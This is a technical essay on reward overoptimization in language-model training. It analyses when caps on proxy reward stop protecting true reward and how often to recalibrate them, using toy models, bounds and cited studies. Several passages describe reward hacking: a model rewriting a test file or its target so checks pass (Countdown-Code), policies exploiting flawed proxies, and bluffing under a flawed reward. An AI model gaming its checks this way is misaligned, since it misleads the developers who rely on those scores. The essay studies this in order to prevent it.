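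$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\big|\le(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi').$$

True reward ranges from −0.5 to 1, so the bound is $1.5\times0.28=0.42$. The actual loss is also 0.42, because all the probability that moved went from the best output to the worst. No smaller bound is possible without knowing more about the outputs.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the gap between proxy and true reward. When a cap holds the mean proxy reward constant, the gap grows by as much as true reward falls, so the two bounds agree.

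Developers usually log KL divergence and not total-variation distance. *Pinsker's inequality* connects them:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi')\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The KL divergence of the later policy from the early one is 0.61 nats, so the inequality limits the distance only to 0.55, while the true distance is 0.28. The bound on the loss rises to 0.83, about twice the actual loss. KL divergence depends on direction. The divergence of the early policy from the later one is 0.33 nats, which gives a slightly tighter limit of 0.41 on the distance.

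The inequality is useless for policies 2 or more nats apart, because its upper limit on total-variation distance reaches 1 at 2 nats, and no total-variation distance can exceed 1. Two nats is a small distance for reinforcement learning. Even at shorter distances, the policy can move very little before the developer has to recalibrate. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in the example, the developer would have to recalibrate before the policy had moved 0.009 nats.

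A larger distance also doesn't always mean a larger error. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs that have no true value, where the proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1. One change moves the policy 0.280 nats but makes the second output less common, so the proxy overestimates by only 0.15. Another moves it just 0.013 nats but makes that output more common, and the overestimate is 0.40. Distance limits how large the error can be, but its actual size depends on which outputs became more common.

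### The argument that a cap should not go stale

There is a strong argument that the drift in the example should never happen. The constrained method keeps the policy as close as possible to a reference policy $\pi_0$ while it holds the mean proxy reward at a target. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that this problem has at most one solution. If some policy of the form

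$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

has the required mean, it is closer to the reference than any other policy with that mean. This policy is an *exponential tilt* of the reference. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Any target between the reference's mean score and the highest possible one has exactly one matching $\lambda$, provided the set of possible outputs is finite.

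The tilt multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its score. Two outputs with the same score get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference. On any one prompt, $g_{\pi_\lambda}(s)$ therefore equals $g_{\pi_0}(s)$ at every score, no matter how strong the tilt is.

In the three-output example, suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 percent, so its mean proxy reward is 0.30. To raise the mean to 0.60, the tilt multiplies the weights of B and C by 3.5, which corresponds to $\lambda\approx1.25$. The weights become 0.70, 1.015 and 0.035, and dividing by their sum gives 40, 58 and 2 percent, exactly the probabilities of the early policy. B is still 29 times as common as C.

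The later policy has the same mean score but is not the solution. Dymetman's identity shows how far from optimal it is. For any policy $q$ with the same mean proxy reward as the tilt,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

For the later policy, this becomes $0.807=0.192+0.615$. Its divergence from the reference, 0.807, is more than four times the 0.192 it needs, and the excess of 0.615 is its divergence from the early policy. Training that minimizes divergence should move the policy in the opposite direction from drift, from the later mix to the early one.

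*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows the geometry for three outputs. Every possible policy is a point in a triangle. Policies with a given mean reward lie on a straight line, and policies at a given divergence from the reference lie on a closed curve around the reference. The line touches the curve at a single point.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the tilt is also the only solution when training uses a KL penalty in place of a fixed target. It also proves that any other policy falls short on the penalized objective by $1/\lambda$ times its divergence from the tilt. For the later policy the shortfall is $0.615/1.25\approx0.49$, which is large given that the proxy only ranges from 0 to 1.

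A real run only comes close to the optimum, so the argument also depends on nearly optimal policies behaving like optimal ones. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the same divergence limit as the tilt and its mean proxy reward is at most $\varepsilon$ lower, its divergence from the tilt is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. In the example, a proxy shortfall of 0.01 limits this divergence to 0.0125 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in true reward to 0.12. The worst policy that meets these conditions loses about 0.05 in true reward, by raising C from 2 to about 4.5 percent. True reward is therefore well protected, although it can fall by more than the proxy shortfall.

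At the optimum, then, the cap does fix true reward. The developer could predict it by grading the reference's outputs, without grading the trained policy. Outputs scoring 0 are worth 0 and outputs scoring 1 are worth 0.95, so the predicted true reward at the cap is $0.6\times0.95=0.57$. In practice, the graded sample may miss rare outputs. C makes up 1 percent of the reference's outputs, so a random sample of 100 would miss it about 37 percent of the time.

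### What has to change for true reward to drift

The argument holds only if training has finished, the only goals are the proxy target and closeness to the reference, and the prompts, reference and proxy stay the same. The calibration run must also have had the same objective. If any of these conditions fails, true reward at the cap can drift.

Training rarely runs until optimization is complete. Policy-gradient training makes outputs that beat the policy's current average more probable, so a common and mediocre output can gain probability before a rare and excellent one does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes how this can stall training when a bad output starts out more common than the best one and its proxy reward lies between the policy's current mean and the best output's score. The policy can then keep producing mostly the bad output for some time, even though the proxy correctly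 ranks the best output higher. Such a policy may reach its target with a very different mix of outputs than the tilt would produce.

Dymetman's identity offers a partial test for this. If the mean proxy reward is constant, any rise in divergence from the fixed reference means the policy is moving away from the tilt. In the example, the logged divergence would rise from 0.192 to 0.807 nats. A falling divergence means the policy is approaching the tilt, but the cap may still be wrong. If the developer calibrated the cap before training had settled, true reward at the cap will change as the policy converges, possibly for the better.

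Other rewards can cause drift even in a fully trained policy. A developer who caps one proxy usually wants the model to keep improving at something else, such as brevity. Let a second reward give C one point and A and B none. With a weight of $\nu$ on this reward, the best policy at a given mean proxy reward becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)+\nu s(y)},$$

where $s(y)$ is the second reward. At $\nu=\ln 29\approx3.4$, C becomes as common as B. The best policy with a mean proxy reward of 0.60 is then exactly the later policy, and further training would keep it there. Dymetman's proof also covers several rewards at once, so true reward would again be fixed if the developer held the mean of the second reward constant too. It drifts because that mean is free to rise.

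New prompts change the mix in a similar way. Convincing wrong answers are more common on harder questions, so the reference might write A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 15 and 15 percent. Tilting this reference to a mean proxy score of 0.60 gives the later policy, which has a true reward of 0.15. If half the prompts are hard, the average true reward is 0.36, even though every policy is optimal.

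Some developers replace the reference with a recent checkpoint during a long run. Gao and colleagues also point out that PPO implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent policy, separately from any penalty on divergence from the initial one. Moving the reference does no harm by itself, because tilting an already tilted policy under the same proxy still produces a tilt of the original reference. It does matter if the policy has drifted for another reason. If B and C are equally common in the drifted policy and it becomes the new reference, the divergence penalty preserves that ratio, whereas a penalty toward the original reference would have reversed the drift.

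Retraining the proxy can also make a cap too low, because it changes what the scores mean. If retraining doubled every score in the example, the reference policy would already average 0.60. An unchanged cap would hold the policy at that score, with a true reward of 0.285, even though training on the same proxy could safely raise the true reward above 0.57.

The cap can also be wrong from the first step if the calibration run had a different objective from the constrained run, as in the penalty-free runs that Moskovitz and colleagues used to find their caps. Without a KL penalty, B and C are equally good ways to earn a point, so how often the policy writes each depends on the optimizer's path. A calibration run might pass a mean proxy score of 0.60 with the later policy's mix of B and C, while the constrained run settles at that score with the early policy's mix. The true reward would then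 be 0.15 in the calibration run and 0.57 in the constrained run.

Gao and colleagues saw a milder difference of this kind between two methods that optimized the same proxies. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. The curves were similar overall, so a cap measured with one method would have been a reasonable first guess for the other.

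### How a per-output cap fails

An average cap fails when a policy swaps good outputs for bad ones with the same score. A per-output cap can fail differently because it still rewards every increase up to the cap, including increases from exploiting the proxy.

With a per-output cap of 1, the early policy in the example can still raise its mean proxy reward by replacing its failed answers, which make up 40 percent of its outputs. True reward rises to 0.97 if it replaces them all with B, but falls to 0.37 if it replaces them all with C. In both cases, the mean proxy reward is 1.0 and no output exceeds the cap. An average cap of 0.60 would have prevented the harmful change, but also the beneficial one.

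The harmful change is most likely on prompts the model can't solve, where the exploit may be its only way to earn the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a test case. A model must combine several given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target to match a trivial sum or rewrite the test to always pass. The true reward, which the model does not see during training, comes from checking the answer against the original problem.

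The reward in this task has a built-in ceiling of 1, but a model that rewrites the test still receives the full reward while its true reward is 0. As with the intent score, lowering the ceiling would only scale the reward down.

The uniqueness argument also shows what a per-output cap does at its best. The tilt now multiplies every output at or above the cap by the same factor. As the tilt grows stronger, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to those outputs. Mean true reward on a prompt therefore approaches

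$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[R\mid r\ge c\big],$$

where $c$ is the cap. In the example, this limit is 0.95. A good per-output cap is thus one above which the reference's own outputs are good on average. The proxy has no preference among those outputs, so only the pull towards the reference keeps their proportions. Each cause of drift that affects an average cap can change these proportions too.

### Checks in small exact models

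Two 2026 papers contain models with so few outputs that every probability and reward is known exactly. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses three possible completions for one prompt:

| Completion | Reference probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

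The proxy gives 60 percent of its weight to acceptability and the rest to an irrelevant feature, on which the third completion scores very high. Under the reference policy, the proxy and acceptability are positively correlated, and mean acceptability is 0.743. Gans shows that as the KL penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on the third completion and mean acceptability falls towards 0.4.

As mean proxy reward increases under the tilts, acceptability rises and then falls. Calculations from Gans's numbers put the peak acceptability at 0.86, where mean proxy reward is about 0.62, so 0.62 is close to the ideal average cap. The tilt at that cap produces the first, second and third completions about 92, 1 and 7 percent of the time. Other policies with a mean of exactly 0.62 differ widely in acceptability. It is 0.9 for a policy that always produces the first completion, and 0.425 for one that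 produces the second 12.5 percent of the time and the third 87.5 percent.

Every completion in this example has its own score, so $g_\pi(s)$ is the same for every policy, but a cap on the average score can still fail. A mean of 0.62 can come from completions that all score 0.62 or from a mix of completions that score 0.48 and 0.64. Unlike in the example with A, B and C, the histogram of scores changes here, so the developer would get a warning from the proxy alone. A stable mean is weaker evidence than a stable distribution of scores.

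On the same model, a per-output cap of 0.62 gives the first and third completions equal rewards. A strong tilt then keeps their original ratio of 49 to 2, and the resulting acceptability is 0.88, slightly better than the best result without a per-output cap.

Wahi's main model has five outputs and two different proxies:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
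| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference has a true reward of 0.31. Wahi optimizes it with exponential tilts and with best-of-n sampling. With proxy A, which overrates the two rarest outputs, true reward peaks at about 0.67 for the tilts and 0.68 for best-of-n, then falls under both.

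We can use this model to test whether a cap measured with one method suits the other. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at 0.680 when $n=8$, where the mean proxy reward is 0.776. The tilt with the same mean proxy reward has a true reward of 0.666, which is close given that a policy with that mean could have any true reward from 0.08 to 0.87. The two methods agree because best-of-8 diverges from the tilt by only 0.012 nats. Changing the method alone does little damage here, since both methods stay near the policy that is closest to the reference among those with the same mean proxy reward.

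Whether a per-output cap helps depends on how common the overrated outputs are in the reference. With proxy A and a cap of 0.8, outputs c, d and e all earn the full reward. Output c is four times as common in the reference as d and e combined, so a strong tilt approaches a true reward of 0.79, well above the uncapped peak. A policy that writes only e earns the same capped reward, but its true reward is 0.10. With proxy B, the overrated output is the most common one. A cap of 0.85 gives full reward to a and c, and a strong tilt approaches a true reward of 0.22, which is worse than no training.

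These invented numbers confirm the reasoning but don't measure how often real outputs behave this way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses real text. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses from a reference model and treated them as the only possible outputs, all equally likely. They then tilted these probabilities towards the responses that a proxy scored highly and calculated the gold reward and KL divergence exactly. As the number of comparisons used to train the proxies increased, gold reward followed the same pattern under tilting as under best-of-n sampling.

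If a gold model can grade the whole pool, the same procedure could calculate the true reward at a cap under perfect optimization. It covers only policies fairly close to the reference, because reweighting 8,192 equally likely responses can't move a policy more than $\ln 8{,}192\approx9$ nats from the reference. It also leaves out most of the rarest outputs. A response that the reference writes once in 100,000 attempts has only about an 8 percent chance of appearing in a prompt's pool, yet a long training run could make it common.

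## How quickly caps go stale: the evidence

Small models with invented probabilities show that a cap can go stale, but not how many training steps it takes. To measure that directly, a developer would hold a cap fixed and keep grading. She sets an average cap $\theta$ at step $t$, continues training under it, and grades the new policy's outputs $k$ steps later. The loss at the cap is

$$\Delta(k)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+k}}[R],\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_P]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+k}}[r_P]=\theta .$$

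For a per-output cap, she would compare the grades of outputs that score near the cap. With 100 grades at each of two steps, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 times the standard deviation of a single grade, so she would probably miss a decline of less than about 0.3 standard deviations.

Runs without a cap provide only indirect evidence. When proxy reward rises and true reward falls, the outputs at each score may have become worse, which would make a cap stale. Alternatively, the highest-scoring outputs may have been bad from the start and only become more common during training. In that case the average true reward at each score never changed, and a per-output cap set at the start would still be right.

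### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

Moskovitz and colleagues directly tested whether caps go stale by holding two caps fixed in dialogue runs three times the standard training length. One of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable. However, their proxies were simple text metrics, and a policy can get the same score from a learned reward model in many more ways.

Dai and colleagues repeated the method with reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the data for these proxies, and the policy started from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. They searched for the cap several times, kept the most cautious value and used ξ-PPO to hold the mean proxy score at that value.

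The gold score, which stands for true reward, kept changing while the proxy score stayed near the cap. From this, Dai and colleagues conclude that proxy reward alone may not be enough to define a threshold for overoptimization. They discuss the result as one of the ways existing methods still overoptimize, which suggests that the gold score fell. Their discussion doesn't quantify the change, so it supports the claim that caps go stale but doesn't show how fast.

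The cause is also uncertain. Response lengths varied more unpredictably under constrained PPO than under any other method tested, so the policy was earning about the same mean score with quite different responses. Drift could explain this, but so could the multipliers, which tend to make this kind of training swing around its target. The researchers had already changed how they bounded the multipliers, because the original bound kept a multiplier high for too long after the score reached its target. A steady fall in gold score at a constant proxy score would point to drift, while a gold score that fell and recovered would point to the multipliers. Recalibration would help with drift, but a cap that was reset mid-swing would soon be wrong again.

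### A search agent with a reward near 0.50

The proxy score can also stay roughly constant without a cap. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One was F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalized excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

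The model answered 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right at step 500 and 19.9 percent at step 1,000, when the training reward was about 0.50. Verma says the reward held at 0.50 during the decline, but also marks it as still rising at step 500. Some of the loss may therefore have come while the proxy was rising, so this resembles a stale cap but isn't a clean example.

The total could stay the same because the reward is a sum of separate terms. Suppose F1 contributes 0.45 and supporting text 0.05. If F1's contribution falls to 0.35 and supporting text's rises to 0.15, the total is still 0.50. The model could earn the points for supporting text even when its answer was wrong. A developer would need to log each term separately to see this exchange.

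The run broke down at around step 1,302, when responses became too long for the limit. Doubling the limit did not prevent another breakdown by step 1,416. Verma blames the way the reward added its terms.

The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain. Two evaluations of the project's best checkpoint, each with 500 samples, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000. The fall is more credible if both of its figures came from the same evaluation, because an error common to both would cancel.

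### Rubric rewards without a cap

Rubric-based training gives a clearer timeline, though the evidence is indirect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions. The proxy reward came from GPT-4o mini, which marked each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to a separate set of test questions. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it only for these periodic checks.

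On the medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model's proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the gold score peaked near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600.

| Test | Policy size | Best gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Share of best score lost |
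|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 10% |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 17% |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18% |
| Science | 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 25% |
| Science | 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 34% |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 32% |

The largest model lost the smallest share on both tests, but the subject mattered more than model size. These figures somewhat overstate the decline because they compare the best of about 30 noisy measurements with an average of later ones, which would show some drop even if quality had stayed constant. This bias matters most for the medical results, where the drop was only 3 to 5 points.

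Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A gold judge whose errors change with the policy could still produce that pattern. The team looked for other signs of exploitation and found that the policy's responses became less varied and more formulaic late in training.

On the science questions used for training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 94.8 percent of the available reward over steps 400 to 600, so the proxy had little room left to rise. Over the same period, its gold score on the test questions averaged 50.4 percent, and it ended near 46. The maximum reward worked much like a per-output cap, and reaching it did not stop the decline. This comes closer to direct evidence, but the comparison is still imperfect because the two scores come from different questions.

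The speed of the decline also depended on the reward. The method the paper is named after leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. With the same model and number of steps, but about half the criteria left out, the science run still peaked near step 200, and its gold score then fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

A smaller experiment by Dai and colleagues found an earlier turning point. They trained Alpaca-7B with ordinary PPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used GPT-4o to compare checkpoints. The proxy reward rose throughout, but the policy's win rate against the starting model fell from 51 percent at step 79 to 47 percent at step 158. The researchers call this a severe decline, although a change of 4 points is modest.

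### A calibration that held for 100 steps

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* provides the best evidence on the other side. Its reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that a math answer is correct, calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers and then frozen. During 100 steps of training on 25,600 answers, the mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy.

This result is relevant to average caps, even though the run had none. At any point in the run, a mean reward of 0.60 would have corresponded to an accuracy between 0.64 and 0.66. True reward at a given average score therefore shifted by at most 0.02 among the policies this run produced, but a policy held at a cap for 100 steps might have changed differently.

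During the run, the policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, and its average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training directly on the answer key lengthened answers by almost the same amount, so the answers probably did not grow because extra length misled the judge.

Still, this was an easy test. The judge had 26 billion parameters and the policy only 1.7 billion. In 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which gave the policy little to learn from. The policy also did not exploit a less accurate judge built on the same underlying model, whose mean reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy, so the run may not have put enough pressure on either judge to reveal a weakness. The result also comes from a single random seed, and the company that ran the test had built the judge.

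Changing the problems shifted the calibration's error much more than 100 steps of training did. In a second experiment, the same model trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The frozen calibration gave a mean reward of 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The reward had gone from about 0.05 too low to 0.11 too high, a shift eight times as large as the whole variation in the first run. The judge accepted about the same share of wrong answers throughout, 9 to 10 percent, so the harder problems, not the training, seem to have caused the error. A developer who changes the mix of prompts should therefore distrust her cap immediately, even if she set it recently.

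### What 100 steps can rule out

The other runs suggest that 100 steps is too few to show that a cap will last. In the rubric experiments, proxy and gold scores were both still rising at step 100, and the gold score peaked at step 200 or later. The search agent's decline appeared between steps 500 and 1,000.

A 100-step test can rule out a fast decline that starts early, but it can miss a slow one. The science run lost about 5.4 points per 100 steps after its peak, which would have been obvious in the math experiment. The search agent lost an average of 1.4 points per 100 steps and the medical run about 0.9, and either rate would have fit within the 2-point band that the math experiment reported. A drift of 2 points per 100 steps would lower true reward at the cap by 20 points if it continued for 1,000 steps.

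Early readings can also be too pessimistic. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used a deliberately flawed reward to train models to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. A model that answered "follows" received a fixed reward $b$, even without a valid proof. A model that answered "does not follow" received $r$, but only if a program accepted its supporting evidence. When a statement did not follow, the model could therefore bluff by answering "follows" and always receive $b$.

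Let $p$ be the share of honest attempts whose evidence the program accepts. An honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so bluffing earns more when $pr/b$ is below 1. But $p$ can rise as the model gets better at producing evidence. In four runs that started with $pr/b=0.95$, the model first moved toward bluffing and then recovered, giving the honest answer on 68 to 85 percent of the relevant statements by step 160. Four comparison runs all ended in bluffing when honest answers earned $r$ at random with the same initial probability, whether or not the evidence was valid.

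Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, so that value could not have predicted the outcome. A single reading during the dip could not have predicted it either. On a harder version of the task with $pr/b=0.92$, the share of honest answers fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 percent by step 160. Bottman and Oblomkov base almost all their claims about final outcomes on runs of at least 100 steps, and even at step 160 some of these runs had not settled. A direct test of a cap also needs readings at several steps, because a low reading might come from a temporary dip and a good one might come before the decline begins.

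### Why step counts do not transfer

The runs differ too much for their step counts to give a general lifetime for a cap.

| Study | Task | Policy size | Proxy | When true reward changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues, capped | Dialogue | GPT-2 | Two text metrics | One of three runs became unstable after about 256,000 steps |
| Dai and colleagues, capped | Following instructions | 7B | Reward models, 774M to 2.7B | Gold score kept changing at the cap |
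| Dai and colleagues, no cap | Following instructions | 7B | Reward model, 7B | Between steps 79 and 158 |
| Yang and colleagues, no cap | Medical questions | 8B | Rubric marked by a model | After about step 240 |
| Yang and colleagues, no cap | Science questions | 8B | Rubric marked by a model | After about step 200 |
| Verma, no cap | Answering by search | 4B | Sum of five terms | Between steps 500 and 1,000 |
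| *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, no cap | Math | 1.7B | Calibrated judge, 26B | No decline in 100 steps |

The meaning of "step" varies between experiments. The standard dialogue run lasted 128,000 steps but had only 100 rounds of training. In the math experiment, each step used 256 answers, so its 100 steps also amount to 100 rounds.

The learning rate matters too, and it was twice as high in the math experiment as in the rubric experiments. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's weights. If every update has size $\eta$ and points in the same direction, the divergence after $k$ steps is proportional to $(k\eta)^2$, so doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps needed to reach a given divergence. If the updates point in random directions, the divergence is proportional to $k\eta^2$, and doubling the rate cuts the number of steps to a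 quarter. Real training lies between these cases. Some steps hardly change the policy, because the outputs within most groups earn equal rewards.

KL divergence avoids these problems because it measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of the number or size of the updates. A distance measured in KL also transfers between models to some extent. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the divergence at which true reward peaked hardly depended on the size of the policy but rose with the size of the proxy reward model, so a distance measured for one reward model would not suit one of a different size.

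Output length also affects the comparison, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats for a 100-token summary and 1 nat for a 1,000-token math solution. A limit taken from short summaries would therefore be far too strict for long solutions.

Even with one task and one proxy, the same distance can have different effects. Dai and colleagues compared KL penalties with their own training method, which assigns a very low value to tokens that rarely or never appear in similar places in the proxy's training data. Policies trained with the new method did not overoptimize, even though they moved further than policies trained with KL penalties that did. KL divergence includes every change in the output distribution, even changes toward responses that the proxy can still judge well.

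The number of unfamiliar tokens in each response may be a better warning. It rose sharply when the older methods overoptimized and stayed low under the new one. The proxy was also less accurate on unfamiliar responses in all three repeated runs. Counting these tokens takes little extra computation because Dai and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the text in its training data as well as to score responses. A developer who uses someone else's reward model may not have the data needed to train it this way.

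## Deciding when to recalibrate

Some caps may go stale within a few hundred steps and others much later, so a developer needs a rule for when to check again. She can recalibrate after a fixed number of steps, or once the policy has moved a set distance since the last calibration. She can also adjust the cap slightly after every check instead of waiting for a full recalibration.

### A fixed interval

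*C-GRPO* recalibrates every 50 steps and presents an experiment and a theoretical argument about how long a threshold lasts. Its thresholds determine how many answers the policy samples for each problem during training. The method first samples two answers. It lists the distinct answers from most to least common until their combined share reaches the threshold, and stops sampling if the list contains only one answer. Otherwise it raises the number of samples to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32.

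In each calibration, the current policy answers 200 held-out problems 32 times each, and the researchers compare the results with an answer key. A weak policy needs high thresholds because its most common answer is often wrong. As the policy improves, the thresholds fall and sampling stops earlier. A 300-step run has six calibrations, which use 38,400 answers in total.

The researchers compared several intervals by training a 7-billion-parameter model on school math problems:

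| Recalibration interval | Answers sampled per problem at step 300 | Total calibration time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 10.4 | 0.25 hours |
| 100 steps | 13.5 | 0.13 hours |
| Never after the start | 18.2 | 0.04 hours |

Older thresholds made the policy sample more than it needed to, but accuracy barely changed. It was 57.2 percent with recalibration every 50 steps and 55.8 percent with recalibration every 100. That difference is smaller than the standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points. Recalibrating every 25 steps doubled the calibration time without a measurable gain in accuracy.

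These results only partly apply to reward caps. The thresholds control how many samples to draw, not how much proxy reward an output can earn. Outdated thresholds were also fairly harmless because they wasted computing time, whereas an outdated cap can reward bad outputs. Finally, the true reward came from an automatic verifier. If an expert had to grade the answers instead, at ten minutes each, checking 38,400 would take about three years of full-time work. The researchers leave graded rewards and preference-model scores to future work.

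Frequent recalibration has two side effects that would probably affect caps too. Training reward dipped at each recalibration and took about five steps to recover, so a developer shouldn't judge a new cap by its first few steps. Each calibration is also another chance to draw an unlucky sample. To guarantee that all the thresholds hold at every calibration, the method would have to divide its permitted error rate by the number of thresholds times the number of calibrations. With five thresholds and six calibrations, a permitted rate of 10 percent would shrink to 0.33 percent per threshold per calibration. The reported experiments did not apply this correction.

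### Why the error might grow with the square root of the interval

The theoretical argument in *C-GRPO* limits how far a threshold $\hat q$ should move in $\Delta$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\hat q^{(t+\Delta)}-\hat q^{(t)}\big|\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\eta\,\Delta\,G^2}{2\beta}} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $G^2$ is the expected squared size of the gradient at convergence. The constant $C$ depends on how the calibration scores are distributed near the threshold. If few scores lie there, a small change in the policy can move the threshold a long way.

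The first step of the proof is the claim that each update adds at most $\eta G^2/2\beta$ nats of divergence, so the total grows at most linearly with the number of updates. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound on total-variation distance that grows with $\sqrt\Delta$. Finally, the share of scores below the threshold changes roughly in proportion to the total-variation distance the policy moves, and so does the threshold itself.

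The first step is the weakest because it bounds the divergence from the initial reference policy, while the error depends on the divergence from the policy at the last calibration. By step 250, the policy may already be far from the reference, and two policies at the same distance from the reference can be up to twice that distance from each other. If the developer knows only their distances from the reference, her bound has to grow with the total length of training, not just with the steps since the last calibration.

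The claimed limit for each update is also doubtful. It relies on the KL penalty balancing the reward gradient, but a penalty discourages large updates without ruling them out. The proof uses the size of the gradient at convergence, although gradients are often larger earlier in training. It also treats divergence as growing in proportion to the number of steps, which is right only if the updates point in random directions. If they all point the same way, the error can grow in proportion to $\Delta$ itself.

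The experiment weakly supports the square root. For thresholds that stay fixed for all 300 steps, a square-root curve through the results for 50 and 100 steps predicts 21.2 samples per problem, and a straight line predicts 25.9. The measured value was 18.2, which is closer to the square-root prediction. But this compares only three runs, and samples per problem measures threshold error only indirectly. Developers can still use the square root as a working assumption.

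### Balancing staleness against expert time

With this assumption, she can calculate a best interval. Suppose a stale cap costs an average of $a\sqrt\Delta$ in true reward over an interval of $\Delta$ steps. Each recalibration costs $b$ in the same units, which comes to $b/\Delta$ per step. The total cost per step is

$$f(\Delta)=a\sqrt\Delta+\frac{b}{\Delta}.$$

The slope of this function is $a/(2\sqrt\Delta)-b/\Delta^2$. It equals zero when $\Delta^{3/2}=2b/a$, so the best interval is

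$$\Delta^*=\left(\frac{2b}{a}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $a=0.01$ and $b=5$. This value of $b$ means that the developer would accept true reward that is 0.05 lower for 100 steps to avoid one round of grading. Then $2b/a=1{,}000$, and the best interval is 100 steps.

| Interval | Cost of staleness | Cost of checks | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
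| 50 steps | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.171 |
| 100 steps | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 200 steps | 0.141 | 0.025 | 0.166 |
| 400 steps | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total loss from staleness and checking by only 11 to 14 percent, so a rough estimate of $a$ and $b$ is enough. At the best interval, the loss from staleness is twice the loss from checking. If it is far more than twice, recalibrating more often would reduce the total.

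She can estimate $a$ from her own run. At each recalibration, she compares true reward at the old cap with its value when she set that cap. Suppose true reward has fallen by 0.3 after 100 steps. If the loss grew with the square root of time, it averaged two thirds of that, or 0.2, over the interval. This gives $a=0.02$ and a new interval of 63 steps. The first estimate will be noisy, so she should change the interval gradually.

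If the loss grows linearly instead, the quantity to minimize becomes $a\Delta+b/\Delta$, and the best interval is $\sqrt{b/a}$. With the same average loss of 0.1 over 100 steps, $a$ is 0.001 and the best interval is 71 steps, so the choice of assumption matters fairly little here. Differences between tasks matter more. In the rubric experiments, gold scores fell about six times as fast on science questions as on medical questions. If two caps went stale at rates this different, the best interval for the faster one would be about 2.4 times shorter.

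### Recalibrating when the policy has moved

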